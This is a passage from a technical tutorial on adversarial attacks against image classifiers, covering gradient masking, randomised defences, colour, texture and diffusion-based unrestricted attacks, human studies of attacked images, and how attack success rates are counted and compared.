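The attacker can avoid the loop by writing the image as x = h(v), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs pass through the loop unchanged, and then optimising v. This can work when, for example, the loop moves every input to the nearest image that some generator can produce, because the attacker can use the generator as h and search over its inputs directly.

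### Random defences

A model may randomly resize the image, or add random noise inside the network, each time it makes a prediction. The gradient then differs between runs, so the gradient from a single run can be a poor guide to how to change the image.

Suppose the average slope of the loss for some pixel is 1, but random variation adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. The gradient from a single run then has the wrong sign about 42% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign is then wrong about 2% of the time.

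This averaging is called *expectation over transformation*. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L(f(r(x)),\, t)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\nabla_x L(f(r(x)),\, t)\big]$$

Here r is one random transformation of the image. At every step the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each and uses the mean gradient. An image built this way tends to fool the model under new random draws too.

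To find out whether randomness is making the attack fail, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing it to a single value. If the attack still fails, something else is wrong. If it succeeds, the attacker can gradually restore the randomness and see when the success rate starts to drop.

*Obfuscated Gradients* tested its repaired attacks on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all said to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks stayed within the distortion limits claimed for each defence and reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. By contrast, the model that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial images kept 47% accuracy, and *Obfuscated Gradients* found no sign of obfuscated gradients in it.

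### Gradients that lead the wrong way

Even a large, exact and repeatable gradient can point in an unhelpful direction. It describes the loss only very close to the current image, so a small bump in the loss can hide the direction that matters over longer distances.

Gomes looked for this effect in 25 CIFAR-10 models. He ran unbounded PGD, bounded PGD with 25 steps, FGSM, AutoAttack, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's scores. Four of his models show how different the results can be. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published training methods, and the other two were trained on images made with PGD or FGSM. The figures are accuracies under untargeted attack, except in the first row.

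| | PGD-trained, 8/255 | FGSM-trained, 16/255 | Feature Scatter | Adversarial Interpolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 66.0% | 71.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 35.0% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 17.0% | 88.5% | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 29.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 61.5% | 70.0% |
| PGD without projection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
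| SPSA, 8/255 | 39.0% | 1.0% | 67.0% | 73.0% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The PGD-trained model behaves as it should. Larger limits reduce its accuracy, and a better attack reduces it a little further.

The FGSM-trained model becomes more accurate under FGSM, and a larger step raises its accuracy further. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for similar models and found that it rises sharply close to the image and then falls quickly, so a single long step lands beyond the peak. PGD takes shorter steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and reduces the accuracy to 0%.

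Adversarial Interpolation was the only one of the 25 models to keep any accuracy under the unbounded attack, at 4%. That figure alone is weak evidence of masking. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test images, so 4% would be eight images. Gomes set the step size of his bounded attacks at a tenth of ε and does not say what he used when there was no ε. If he kept the step size from the 16/255 runs, 25 steps could move a pixel by at most 40/255, far less than the whole range. A longer run might have made the model misclassify the last eight images too.

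But the step budget is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same attack brought the other 24 models to 0%, including several that were much more robust under AutoAttack. The bounded results also suggest masking. Doubling PGD's limit lowered Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy by only 3.5 points, compared with 21.5 for the PGD-trained model. AutoAttack reduced Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy to 39% at a limit where PGD had left it at 73.5%.

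#### Getting past a misleading gradient

Random restarts are the easiest fix, since a run that starts on the other side of a bump in the loss surface may not have to cross it. A transfer attack from a similar undefended model doesn't use the defended model's gradients.

Gradient-free attacks can help for a different reason. They compare the model's scores at separate points around the image, and if those points are farther apart than the bumps are wide, the estimate follows the broader slope. SPSA reduced the FGSM-trained model's accuracy to 1%, compared with 77% under FGSM. But against Adversarial Interpolation, SPSA barely beat PGD (73.0% accuracy against 73.5%), while AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%. A gradient-free attack's failure to beat PGD therefore doesn't show that the gradients are sound. Carlini and colleagues add that randomised defences often defeat gradient-free attacks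 too, because the score differences are partly noise.

### Why 100% does not prove that the gradients are sound

Gomes identified six of his 25 models as masking their gradients. Five of them, including Feature Scatter, fell to 0% accuracy under the unbounded attack, so the test would have caught only one of the six.

#### Passing every test

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) treats the five tests from *Obfuscated Gradients* as enough to rule out masking. Its defence adds a second network that tries to recover the correct label from the one an attack produced. On CIFAR-10 the defence passed all five tests, including one in which its accuracy fell to 0% under PGD with a limit large enough to allow any pixel values.

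That 0% may be weak evidence about gradients. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.007, which can move a pixel by at most 0.28. At a limit of 64/255, or about 0.25, the same number of steps left 8.12% accuracy. If the unbounded run used the same step size and began with random noise as large as its limit, the noise may have destroyed most of the pictures before the first step.

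Their other results give a better reason for doubt:

| Untargeted attack | Ordinary adversarial training | With the added network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack, L-infinity | 39.01% | 39.43% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.00% | 43.17% |
| DDN, L2 | 0.09% | 10.63% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN both look for the smallest L2 change. Their success rates agree on the ordinary model but differ by 32.5 points on the defended one. If both had the same limit on the size of that change, then for at least 32.5% of the images, the Carlini-Wagner attack missed an adversarial image that existed within the limit. These misses would account for most of its 43% failure rate.

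Zhou and colleagues state an L2 limit of 0.5 for both attacks. An accuracy of 0.00% looks too low for an adversarially trained model at that distance, so the limit may not have applied. In that case, the 43% would clearly violate the 100% rule, on a model that had passed the unbounded test with PGD.

The loss may be part of the cause. The defence multiplies the first network's probabilities by a table of correction probabilities, and the attacks compute their losses on the result. The Carlini-Wagner margin works much worse on probabilities than on logits. But the loss can't be the whole cause, because the same defence kept only 1.46% under the same attack when combined with a different training method, TRADES.

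#### Success at an inflated distance

Masking can also distort the distance while leaving the success rate at 100%. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) reports a clear case on MNIST. It studies models trained with a method that protects the privacy of the training data by capping each example's influence and adding noise to the weight updates. Earlier work had suggested that some settings of this method also made models more robust.

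On models with certain settings, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. These models had larger gradients than an ordinary model, and a higher share of their gradients were exactly zero. Boenisch and colleagues then built three models that masked their gradients on purpose and compared them with an ordinary model of the same architecture. In these three models, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large.

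| Model | Distance for 100% success, Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack success within 1 | Boundary Attack success within 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Private, influence cap 5 | 1.34 | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Private, influence cap 6 | 1.64 | 80.7% | 95.2% |
| Private, influence cap 7 | 1.82 | 82.7% | 99.8% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack, run for 20,000 steps with no distance limit, succeeded on every image for all three private models, so these models pass the unbounded test. Measured by the distances of the adversarial examples it found, they are 12% to 52% more robust than the ordinary model. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, gives the opposite ranking. Within a distance of 1, it fooled the private models on more than 80% of images and the ordinary model on only 19%.

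Some of the Carlini-Wagner images for the last model were entirely black. Even a digit with only four fully white pixels is an L2 distance of 2 from a black image, so the 1.82 in the table is presumably an average, and the attack must have gone much farther on some images. The Boundary Attack found an adversarial image within a distance of 2 for 99.8% of the images it tried. With no limit on distance and thousands of steps, an attack can keep changing an image until the label changes, even when its gradients point in poor directions.

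Running both attacks on every image and keeping the smaller distance would correct most of this error. In Boenisch and colleagues' own results, a black-box attack beat a white-box one, which was a sign of the error. The unbounded success rate alone could not show that the black-box attack did better.

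## When a success is a mistake by the model

The usual success test ignores what the picture shows, so the black images that the Carlini-Wagner attack produced on MNIST counted as successes, although nobody could read a digit in them. An unbounded attack that starts from a picture of a cat and targets "truck" can even produce a picture of a truck, for which "truck" is the correct label.

### What the final image can show

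| What people see | What it means if the model outputs "truck" |
| --- | --- |
| A cat, perhaps noisy or oddly coloured | The model has made a mistake |
| Nothing recognisable | No label on the list is right |
| A truck | The model is right |

The unrecognisable images are the hardest to judge. An ordinary classifier has to label every image, even static, so the label alone is little evidence of a mistake. A very high probability for "truck" is still an error, though. Under the contest rules that Brown and colleagues proposed, the attacker wins nothing for such an image.

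Whether a success is a mistake by the model also depends on when the attack stops. Suppose an attack gradually turns an image of a cat into one of a truck, and the model's label changes to "truck" before people would change theirs. Every image between those two points is a cat that the model misclassifies as a truck. If the attack continues past the second point and keeps only its last image, the model's label for that image is correct, and the earlier mistakes are not recorded.

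An attack on an undefended network usually changes the model's label long before it would change a person's. Brendel and colleagues reported a median L2 distance of 0.40 for ResNet-50, which is far too small to turn one object into another, so the model was wrong about most of their images even though the attack had no norm limit.

### Why adversarially trained models give recognisable images

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a targeted attack to generate images. They trained a ResNet-50 to withstand L2 changes of up to 3.5, on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes such as dogs, birds and crabs. They then ran targeted PGD for 500 steps with a step size of 1 and an L2 limit of 300.

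That limit hardly restricts the attack. If the pixel values of a 224 by 224 colour image are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the farthest valid image is only about 296 away. The attacked images looked like members of the target class, so the model's answers were reasonable, even though each one counted as a success by the usual measure.

Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to the training, which minimises the worst loss within a distance of 3.5 of each training image. If a faint pattern could switch the label within that distance, the loss would be high, so the model learns not to depend on such patterns. The changes that still move the logits are then mostly large and visible. Ordinary training doesn't penalise dependence on faint patterns, so they keep their influence and the gradient points toward them.

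Researchers disagree on the details of how adversarial training produces this effect. *MAGIC* (2022), which generates images from a mildly robust classifier, cites one account in which the model learns more high-level features and another in which its gradients stay closer to the set of natural images. The effect is also useful for image generation. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) steers an image generator with a robust classifier's gradients, and reports better pictures than an ordinary classifier gives with the same random seed and class label.

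Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence about ordinary networks in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They averaged the gradients of up to 30 networks and found that with a common optimiser the average shrank toward zero. They conjecture that the gradients of normally trained models lack meaning and point in random directions. The shrinkage shows that the networks' gradients point in different directions, but not what image an attack on any one network would produce.

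#### When a robust model is still wrong

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a successful image shows the target. Santurkar and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras. Attacks on the L2-trained model changed visible features of the animals, such as their stripes. A model trained against L-infinity changes appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and attacks from zebra to horse did not produce a plausible horse. If adding sky to a picture of a zebra makes the model label it "horse", the model has made a real mistake, no matter how much the image has changed. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, since a model can separate the two classes by their backgrounds without learning much about either animal.

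#### Why a second classifier can't replace a person

A result from Santurkar and colleagues suggests that another network can't reliably settle what an image shows. They generated ImageNet pictures by running attacks from blurry random starting images, then computed the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels each picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes. Their pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs.

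The generated images had a much worse Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) than BigGAN's, at 36.0 against 7.4. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The paper's explanation is that the images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer between models, so the second classifier is also likely to be confident. Two networks can therefore agree on the label "truck" even when no truck is visible.

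### The same model can yield noise or a picture

Whether an attack produces a recognizable picture or noise depends on how it builds the image as well as on how robust the model is. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used CLIP, a family of models that turn images and captions into lists of numbers and place matching pairs close together. They ran a targeted attack with a caption as the target instead of a class, changing an image until its list pointed in nearly the same direction as the caption's.

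When they optimised the pixels directly, they got the usual noise-like patterns. They then wrote the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}(P_r)\Big)$$

Each layer P_r is an image of r by r pixels, with r running from 1 to 224, and is stretched to full size before the layers are summed. The tanh keeps the pixel values in the valid range, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attacker optimises all the layers at once. At each of 100 steps, Fort and Whitaker averaged the gradient over 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image and over three CLIP models.

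On their own, the shifts, noise and extra models produced images with some structure but no coherence. Adding the layers produced recognisable scenes, such as an erupting volcano.

A rough calculation suggests why the layers help. One value in the 1 by 1 layer affects all 50,176 pixels of a colour channel, so its gradient is the sum of theirs, ignoring the tanh. This sum is 50,176 times as large as one pixel's gradient if the gradients are all equal, but only about 224 times as large if their signs are random, because they mostly cancel. Coarse layers therefore respond much more strongly to broad, consistent changes than to pixel noise. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of the effect.

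Their evidence is mostly example pictures. Quality varied between runs and captions, and some CLIP models worked poorly as generators for no obvious reason. They also had to penalise similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tended to give high scores to images that spelled out the caption's content. A picture of a cat with the word "truck" across it doesn't fit any of the three rows in the table above very well.

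From these results, Fort and Whitaker suggest that adversarial examples may result from optimisation that ignores the structure of natural images, rather than from a fundamental limitation of the models. This is only partly convincing, because although a better way of building images shows that the model also responds to real features, the model still gives the noise a high score, and an attacker can use that noise.

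### Colour and texture attacks

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) presents two unrestricted attacks, which limit the kind of change instead of its size.

The colour attack, cAdv, removes the colour from the photograph and gives the grey version to a network that colours pictures. That network accepts hints, small patches of colour at chosen places. The attacker uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier outputs the target. To keep the result plausible, the attack divides the picture into eight colour regions and measures the colouring network's confidence in each. It takes 50 starting hints from the original colours of the four regions with the highest confidence. This should keep a road grey while still allowing an umbrella to change colour.

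An easier version of the attack changes the colouring network's weights without requiring the colours to be plausible. In one example, it turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the scene "tench", a fish. This is a mistake because the car on the road was still easy to see, and people would still label the image "car". It shows that the classifier associates that colour with the fish.

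The texture attack, tAdv, first picks a photograph of the target class that resembles the original in a network's internal features. It then moves the original's texture statistics toward those of that photograph while lowering the targeted cross-entropy. Only the small number of optimisation steps limits how far the result can be from the original. Running the attack for too long can spoil the picture, because it copies part of the target's appearance.

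In white-box targeted tests on three undefended ImageNet models, cAdv succeeded on at least 99.7% of images and tAdv on at least 97.9%. Bhattad and colleagues report user studies in which people found the resulting images photorealistic. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which recolours images using a library of realistic colour distributions, also says that unrestricted attacks can make changes people don't notice.

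### Guiding a diffusion model toward a wrong label

More recent attacks use diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images. Such a model creates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) steers this process toward a picture that shows one class but that the classifier labels as another.

1. Draw an image of random noise.
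2. Let the diffusion model remove a little noise. It predicts the noise once with the true class y as a guide and once without, and the attack exaggerates the difference to steer the picture toward y.
3. Push the result slightly toward the target class t.
4. If the attacker wants the picture to resemble a particular photograph, add a matching amount of noise to that photograph and blend it in. A saliency map, which marks the areas that matter most for class y, sets the blend.
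5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image is clean, 1,000 steps in all.
6. Keep the image if the classifier outputs t. Then add noise to it again, shift that noise toward the target, and start another round. There are three rounds.

The push in step 3 is

$$\tilde{x} = \bar{x} + s\,\sigma^2\, \nabla_{\bar{x}} \ln p_t(\bar{x})$$

where x̄ is the image after step 2, σ² is the variance of the random noise in that step and s is a strength setting, 0.3 in the experiments. Since −ln p_t is the targeted cross-entropy, this is a raw gradient step like those in the basic attack. The next round of noise removal pulls the image back toward natural pictures of class y, and this takes the place of a norm ball.

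The classifier was trained on clean images, but x̄ is mostly noise for much of the run, so the early gradients may guide the attack poorly. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* by giving the classifier an estimate of the finished image at each step. Huang and Tang do the same when they attack face recognition, but not when they attack classifiers.

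#### Success rates

Huang and Tang ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. The last two columns give the average rate when they tried the same images on nine other models.

| Attacked model | PGD | ScoreAdv | PGD, other models | ScoreAdv, other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 23.8% | 51.2% |
| VGG19 | 97.5% | 100.0% | 20.8% | 50.9% |
| Inception v3 | 94.2% | 93.4% | 18.9% | 49.8% |
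| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 86.4% | 88.7% | 25.0% | 57.3% |

The 100% rule doesn't apply to these figures. The diffusion model keeps the image close to class y, so even a perfect search may fail to reach some target classes.

ScoreAdv's advantage is largest on the other models. This could mean that it finds errors many networks share, or that some pictures contain visible features of the target class, which any good classifier would pick up. The success test can't tell which explanation is right, because it checks only that the classifier outputs t.

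#### Image quality

Huang and Tang assess the images with four automatic measures and no human judges. LPIPS is a distance computed from a network's internal features, PSNR measures the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and SSIM compares local structure.

| Attack | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower) | PSNR (higher) | SSIM (higher) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 72.7 | 0.276 | 23.9 | 0.654 |
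| cAdv | 69.6 | 0.246 | 24.1 | 0.706 |
| Natural Color Fool | 70.9 | 0.355 | 15.0 | 0.609 |
| ScoreAdv | 44.9 | 0.124 | 30.8 | 0.832 |

The comparison with PGD is less impressive than it looks. PGD's PSNR of 23.9 means that a pixel value typically changed by about 16 levels out of 255, so its limit must have been at least 16/255, twice the common one. ScoreAdv's PSNR of 30.8 means a typical change of about 7 levels.

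Raising an attack's success rate can also lower the quality of its images. In Huang and Tang's tests, a stronger push toward the target raised the success rate, but too strong a push damaged the images. Jiang and colleagues warn that an attack which optimises success and resemblance together can raise its success rate by producing images that look less like the originals. Their method pursues the two goals separately, first adjusting the diffusion model until it reliably reproduces the original photograph and only then searching for a wrong label.

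### What human judges found

*SCOOTER* turns the loose idea of an unrestricted adversarial example into three conditions. Suppose the original image has exactly one correct label and the model gets it right. A changed image then qualifies if:

- people most often give it the same label as the original;
- the model gives it a different label;
- people's average rating of how modified such images look is within a tolerance Δ of their average for real images from the same source.

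For a targeted attack, the model's new label must also be t. Assuming that each image has only one correct label prevents an attacker from claiming success when the model correctly names a second object in the photograph.

The framework's study tested the condition that attacked images look unmodified. It covered six published attacks and had 346 participants, who had to pass a colour-vision test and a short comprehension check. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with six hidden attention checks. The tolerance was 0.2 points.

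The study tested whether the ratings were close enough to reject the assumption that the averages differed by more than 0.2. It used this test because failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't prove that they are alike.

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
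| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

None of the six passed. Even AdvPP, the best of them, had a gap of 1.11 points, more than five times the tolerance. Natural Color Fool had the highest success rate and the lowest rating from people.

These figures come from untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Fooling this model may take cruder changes to the image than fooling the undefended models in the original papers, which could explain part of the conflict with Bhattad and colleagues' user studies. *SCOOTER* also raises the possibility that the examples in the original papers were selected because they were flattering.

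The participants judged whether an image looked modified and did not name what it showed. A lizard with bright red patches has obviously been modified but is still recognizable as a lizard. A model that classifies it as something else has made a mistake, so these six failures don't show that the attacks' successes were false. ACA is the most doubtful case, because its outputs are new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object abstractly.

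#### Automatic measures against people

*SCOOTER* also ranked the attacks with eight automatic measures, and the combined ranking was almost the reverse of the human one. Natural Color Fool was first, and AdvPP and ACA were last. Sample size may explain part of this, because one of the measures, a relative of FID, tends to be too high for small sets of images. AdvPP supplied only about 240 successful images, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool.

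Measures that compare each changed image with its original don't have that problem, but they did poorly too. The best of the 15 the study tried rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's ratings. ScoreAdv's good LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM figures are therefore weak evidence that people would think its images were unmodified, and no direct evidence of which class people would name.

### Which successes to count

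Researchers who study models' errors have good reason to count a success only if people still give the image its original label. Suppose an attack turns 100 pictures of cats into images that an ordinary model calls trucks, and does the same against a robust model. People still see a cat in 95 of the images made against the ordinary model. In those made against the robust model, they see a cat in 20, a truck in 70 and nothing recognisable in 10. The attack's raw success rate is 100% against both models, but the robust model was right about the 70 images in which people see a truck.

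A researcher who is testing the optimiser can use the raw rate, because what people see in the image doesn't affect whether the search worked. In the example, a human filter would lower the robust model's figure to 20%, and the researcher might then look for a bug that doesn't exist. The raw rate is also cheap and easy to reproduce, whereas a study that follows the *SCOOTER* plan costs about £215 per attack.

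The raw rate is misleading when a paper uses it to say how often a model was fooled. To support that claim, a paper must ask people what they see in the adversarial images, with the original class, the target class, both and neither as possible answers. The filtered rate is also flawed, because it depends on where the attack stops as well as on the model. An attacker who wants to show mistakes should save the successful image closest to the original, not the last one.

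For models that describe pictures in words, Liu and colleagues take a position between the two. They use GPT-4 to check whether the description mentions the target object, and count the attack as a failure if GPT-4 rates the image as badly corrupted. This removes unrecognisable images with little effort, but it would not catch a clean picture in which a truck has replaced the cat. Their perturbation limit of 8/255 makes such a picture unlikely, but this case matters most in an unbounded attack on a robust model.

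## How the success rate is counted and what changes it

Two papers can report different success rates for the same attack on the same model because they count successes differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Some compare unlike quantities, and others use a rate that poorly measures what the conclusion is about. The paper is about red teaming, in which testers try to make AI systems misbehave, but the argument applies to image classifiers too.

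For a targeted attack, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,t)\in S} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x'_t) = t\big]$$

S is the set of attempts, |S| is their number, and each attempt has a starting image x and a target label t. The attack returns an image x′ₜ, which adds 1 to the sum if the model gives it the label t and 0 if not. The rate therefore depends on which attempts are in S, the test for success, and any limits on the attack.

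### Which images to include

Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an attack counts as a success only if the model classified the original image correctly. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 test images right, and a weak untargeted attack makes it misclassify 80 of those 800, while the other 200 stay wrong. The success rate is 10% if only the 800 images are counted, but 28% if all 1,000 are counted and every misclassified image is a success.

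| Counting rule | Successes | Images | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every image the model gets wrong after the attack | 280 | 1,000 | 28% |
| Only images the model got right before the attack | 80 | 800 | 10% |
| New errors as a share of all images | 80 | 1,000 | 8% |

Under the first rule, an attack that returned every image unchanged would have a 20% success rate, and a less accurate model would look easier to attack even if the attack did nothing.

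Unchanged images are less likely to count as successes in targeted attacks, because the model must already assign them to the target class. But they count more often when a paper reports the easiest target for each image, because if the model already outputs a wrong class, that class is the easiest target and requires no change. For this reason, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* used only correctly classified images on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it used the first 1,000 test images, with a model that was 80% accurate. If about a fifth of those images had a distance of zero, the average distance of 0.17 for the easiest target corresponds to about 0.21 for the images the model classified correctly.

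Images that already show the target class can also inflate the rate. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compute a single pattern, add it to every test image, and define the success rate as the percentage of these images that the model assigns to the target class. This definition does not exclude images of that class. One in ten CIFAR-10 test images shows a ship, so if those images are counted, a pattern with no effect would score about 10% with "ship" as the target. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the same mistake would add at most one percentage point.

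Keeping only correctly classified images creates a different problem when a researcher compares models, because each model gets different images right and is therefore tested on a different set. The simplest remedy is to use only the images that every model classifies correctly. This leaves out the hardest photographs, so the result applies only to the easier part of the test set.

The success rate also depends on how unfinished attempts are counted. In the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues describe, each program had 500 seconds to process 100 images. Images that weren't finished in time scored zero but stayed in the denominator. If an attack finishes 900 of 1,000 images and succeeds on 810, its success rate is 81% under this rule, but 90% if the unfinished images are dropped.

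### What counts as a success

A paper that counts any wrong class will usually report a higher rate than one that requires the target. One team won both attack tracks of the 2017 competition, with a score of 78% for its untargeted program and 40% for its targeted one. (The programs differed, and neither could query the models it had to fool, so the gap shows more than the effect of the counting rule.)

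Some papers also count an image as a success if the target is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. Xu and colleagues report both rates for ImageNet with "hen" as the target:

| Attacked models | Target is the top class | Target is in the top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet | 85.1% | 97.5% |
| ResNet | 77.2% | 95.2% |
| Vision transformer | 63.4% | 94.6% |
| Swin, another kind of transformer | 40.8% | 99.7% |

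Swin is the hardest of these to attack by the first measure and the easiest by the second. Xu and colleagues include the top-five rate because ImageNet has many similar classes, such as "hen" and "partridge". That is a sensible reason, but the classifier still outputs some other label in many of the extra successes. For image search engines, they also define a broad success rate that counts results from a related class, such as another kind of bird when the target is a hen.

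The success test should also use the rounded 8-bit image, because rounding can undo a small change, as explained in the section on gradient steps. Skipping rounding can inflate the success rate of attacks that make the smallest changes. The inflation can be greatest on the least robust models, because attacks on them need only tiny changes.

What people see in the image is a further possible condition, which the previous section discussed.

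### How the choice of target changes the rate

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports three results for each attack. The average case uses a random wrong class as the target for each image. The other two come from attacking every wrong class: the best case for the attacker keeps the result for the easiest class, and the worst case keeps the result for the hardest.

The difference can be very large for a weak attack. These are the success rates of the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

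| | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 100% | 2% | 0% |

These failures occurred because the gradient at the starting image didn't point toward most targets. A distance limit did not cause them, since the experiment searched for any step length that reached the target. An iterative version of the same attack had a success rate of 99% for random ImageNet targets and 98% for the hardest.

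Suppose an attack on a ten-class model has a 50% chance of reaching each of the nine wrong classes, independently. It reaches at least one of them for 99.8% of images and all nine for 0.2%. A paper could therefore report a success rate of 99.8%, 50% or 0.2% for the same attack, depending on which of the three cases it uses.

A rate below 100% also distorts the average distance, because papers usually average over successes only. In the same paper's comparison of losses on MNIST, the margin computed on probabilities gave these results:

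| | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 80% | 44% | 18% |
| Average L2 distance of successes | 4.55 | 3.22 | 2.93 |

The hardest targets seem to be the closest, probably because the attack reached the hardest class only for the few images that were close to it.

Another common choice is the class the model considers least likely for the original image. Finding it takes one prediction, whereas finding the hardest class takes an attack on every class, and the two may differ. The least likely class can also vary between models for the same image, which is a drawback when comparing them. A researcher can avoid this by drawing a random target once and using it for every model.

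#### One target for every image

Many papers instead choose one target class for the whole test set. Xu and colleagues used "bicycle" as the target in their main CIFAR-100 experiments and reported an average success rate of 94.5%. They later tried four other classes. The ResNet and transformer figures below appear to be averages over several networks of each type.

| Target | ResNet | Vision transformer |
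| --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| Tiger | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| Motorcycle | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| Cup | 65.3% | 97.9% |
| Road | 14.6% | 93.1% |
| Average of the five | 68.9% | 94.8% |

The two architectures look almost equally easy to attack when "bicycle" is the only target, but their success rates differ by 78.5 points when the target is "road". Xu and colleagues suggest that models recognise some classes by features, such as colour, that a small perturbation can't easily imitate.

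These figures come from a bounded transfer attack, so we shouldn't expect them to reach 100%. The pattern can change a pixel value by at most 32/255, and Xu and colleagues compute it with CLIP, without access to the models they attack. A strong unbounded white-box attack should also make the ResNets predict "road", although the required distance may still vary a lot with the target.

### Why rates at a fixed confidence margin are not comparable

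Some attacks count a success only if the target's lead in logits reaches the confidence margin κ. Write m for this lead:

$$m(x') = z_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x')$$

Now make a second model by multiplying all the logits of the first by ten. The class with the highest logit stays the same, so the two models give every image the same label. But the lead on the second model is 10m, so

$$10\,m(x') \ge \kappa \quad\text{exactly when}\quad m(x') \ge \frac{\kappa}{10}$$

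A requirement of κ = 5 on the second model is only as strict as κ = 0.5 on the first.

In the two-pixel example from the section on gradient steps, the attack could never reach κ = 5. If the model's logits are multiplied by ten, the target's lead is 4 instead of 0.4 at step three and 12 instead of 1.2 at step four, so the attack succeeds at step four. An attack that takes signed steps on the logit margin follows the same path on both models, because multiplying the gradient by ten doesn't change its signs. The success rate on this image goes from 0% to 100%, although both models make identical decisions.

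The size of the logits can differ by more than a factor of ten between trained networks. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a temperature during training but not afterwards, so the network learns to produce much larger logits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average for a network distilled at a temperature of 100, compared with 5.8 for the ordinary network. A margin of κ = 5 is 86% of the ordinary network's total and 1% of the distilled network's. The paper's main evaluation used κ = 0, so this difference did not affect its success rates.

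Requiring a minimum probability has the same fault. In a two-class model, the target class reaches a probability of 90% when its logit exceeds the other by about 2.2. Multiplying the logits by ten reduces the required lead to about 0.22 on the original scale.

The margin κ is useful in transfer attacks. In the paper's MNIST experiment, adversarial images built against one ordinary network were tested on another, and the success rate on the second rose steadily with κ, levelling off near 100% at about κ = 20. These margins can be compared because they all apply to the same attacked network, but the value 20 has no special meaning for a network with different logits.

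For comparisons between models, κ = 0 is the safest choice. A researcher who needs confident errors can set κ separately for each model, for example at half the median lead of the correct class on unmodified images. Multiplying the logits by ten then multiplies κ by ten as well. (The next section takes up a study of κ on 18 models.)

### Limits on steps, time, queries and distance

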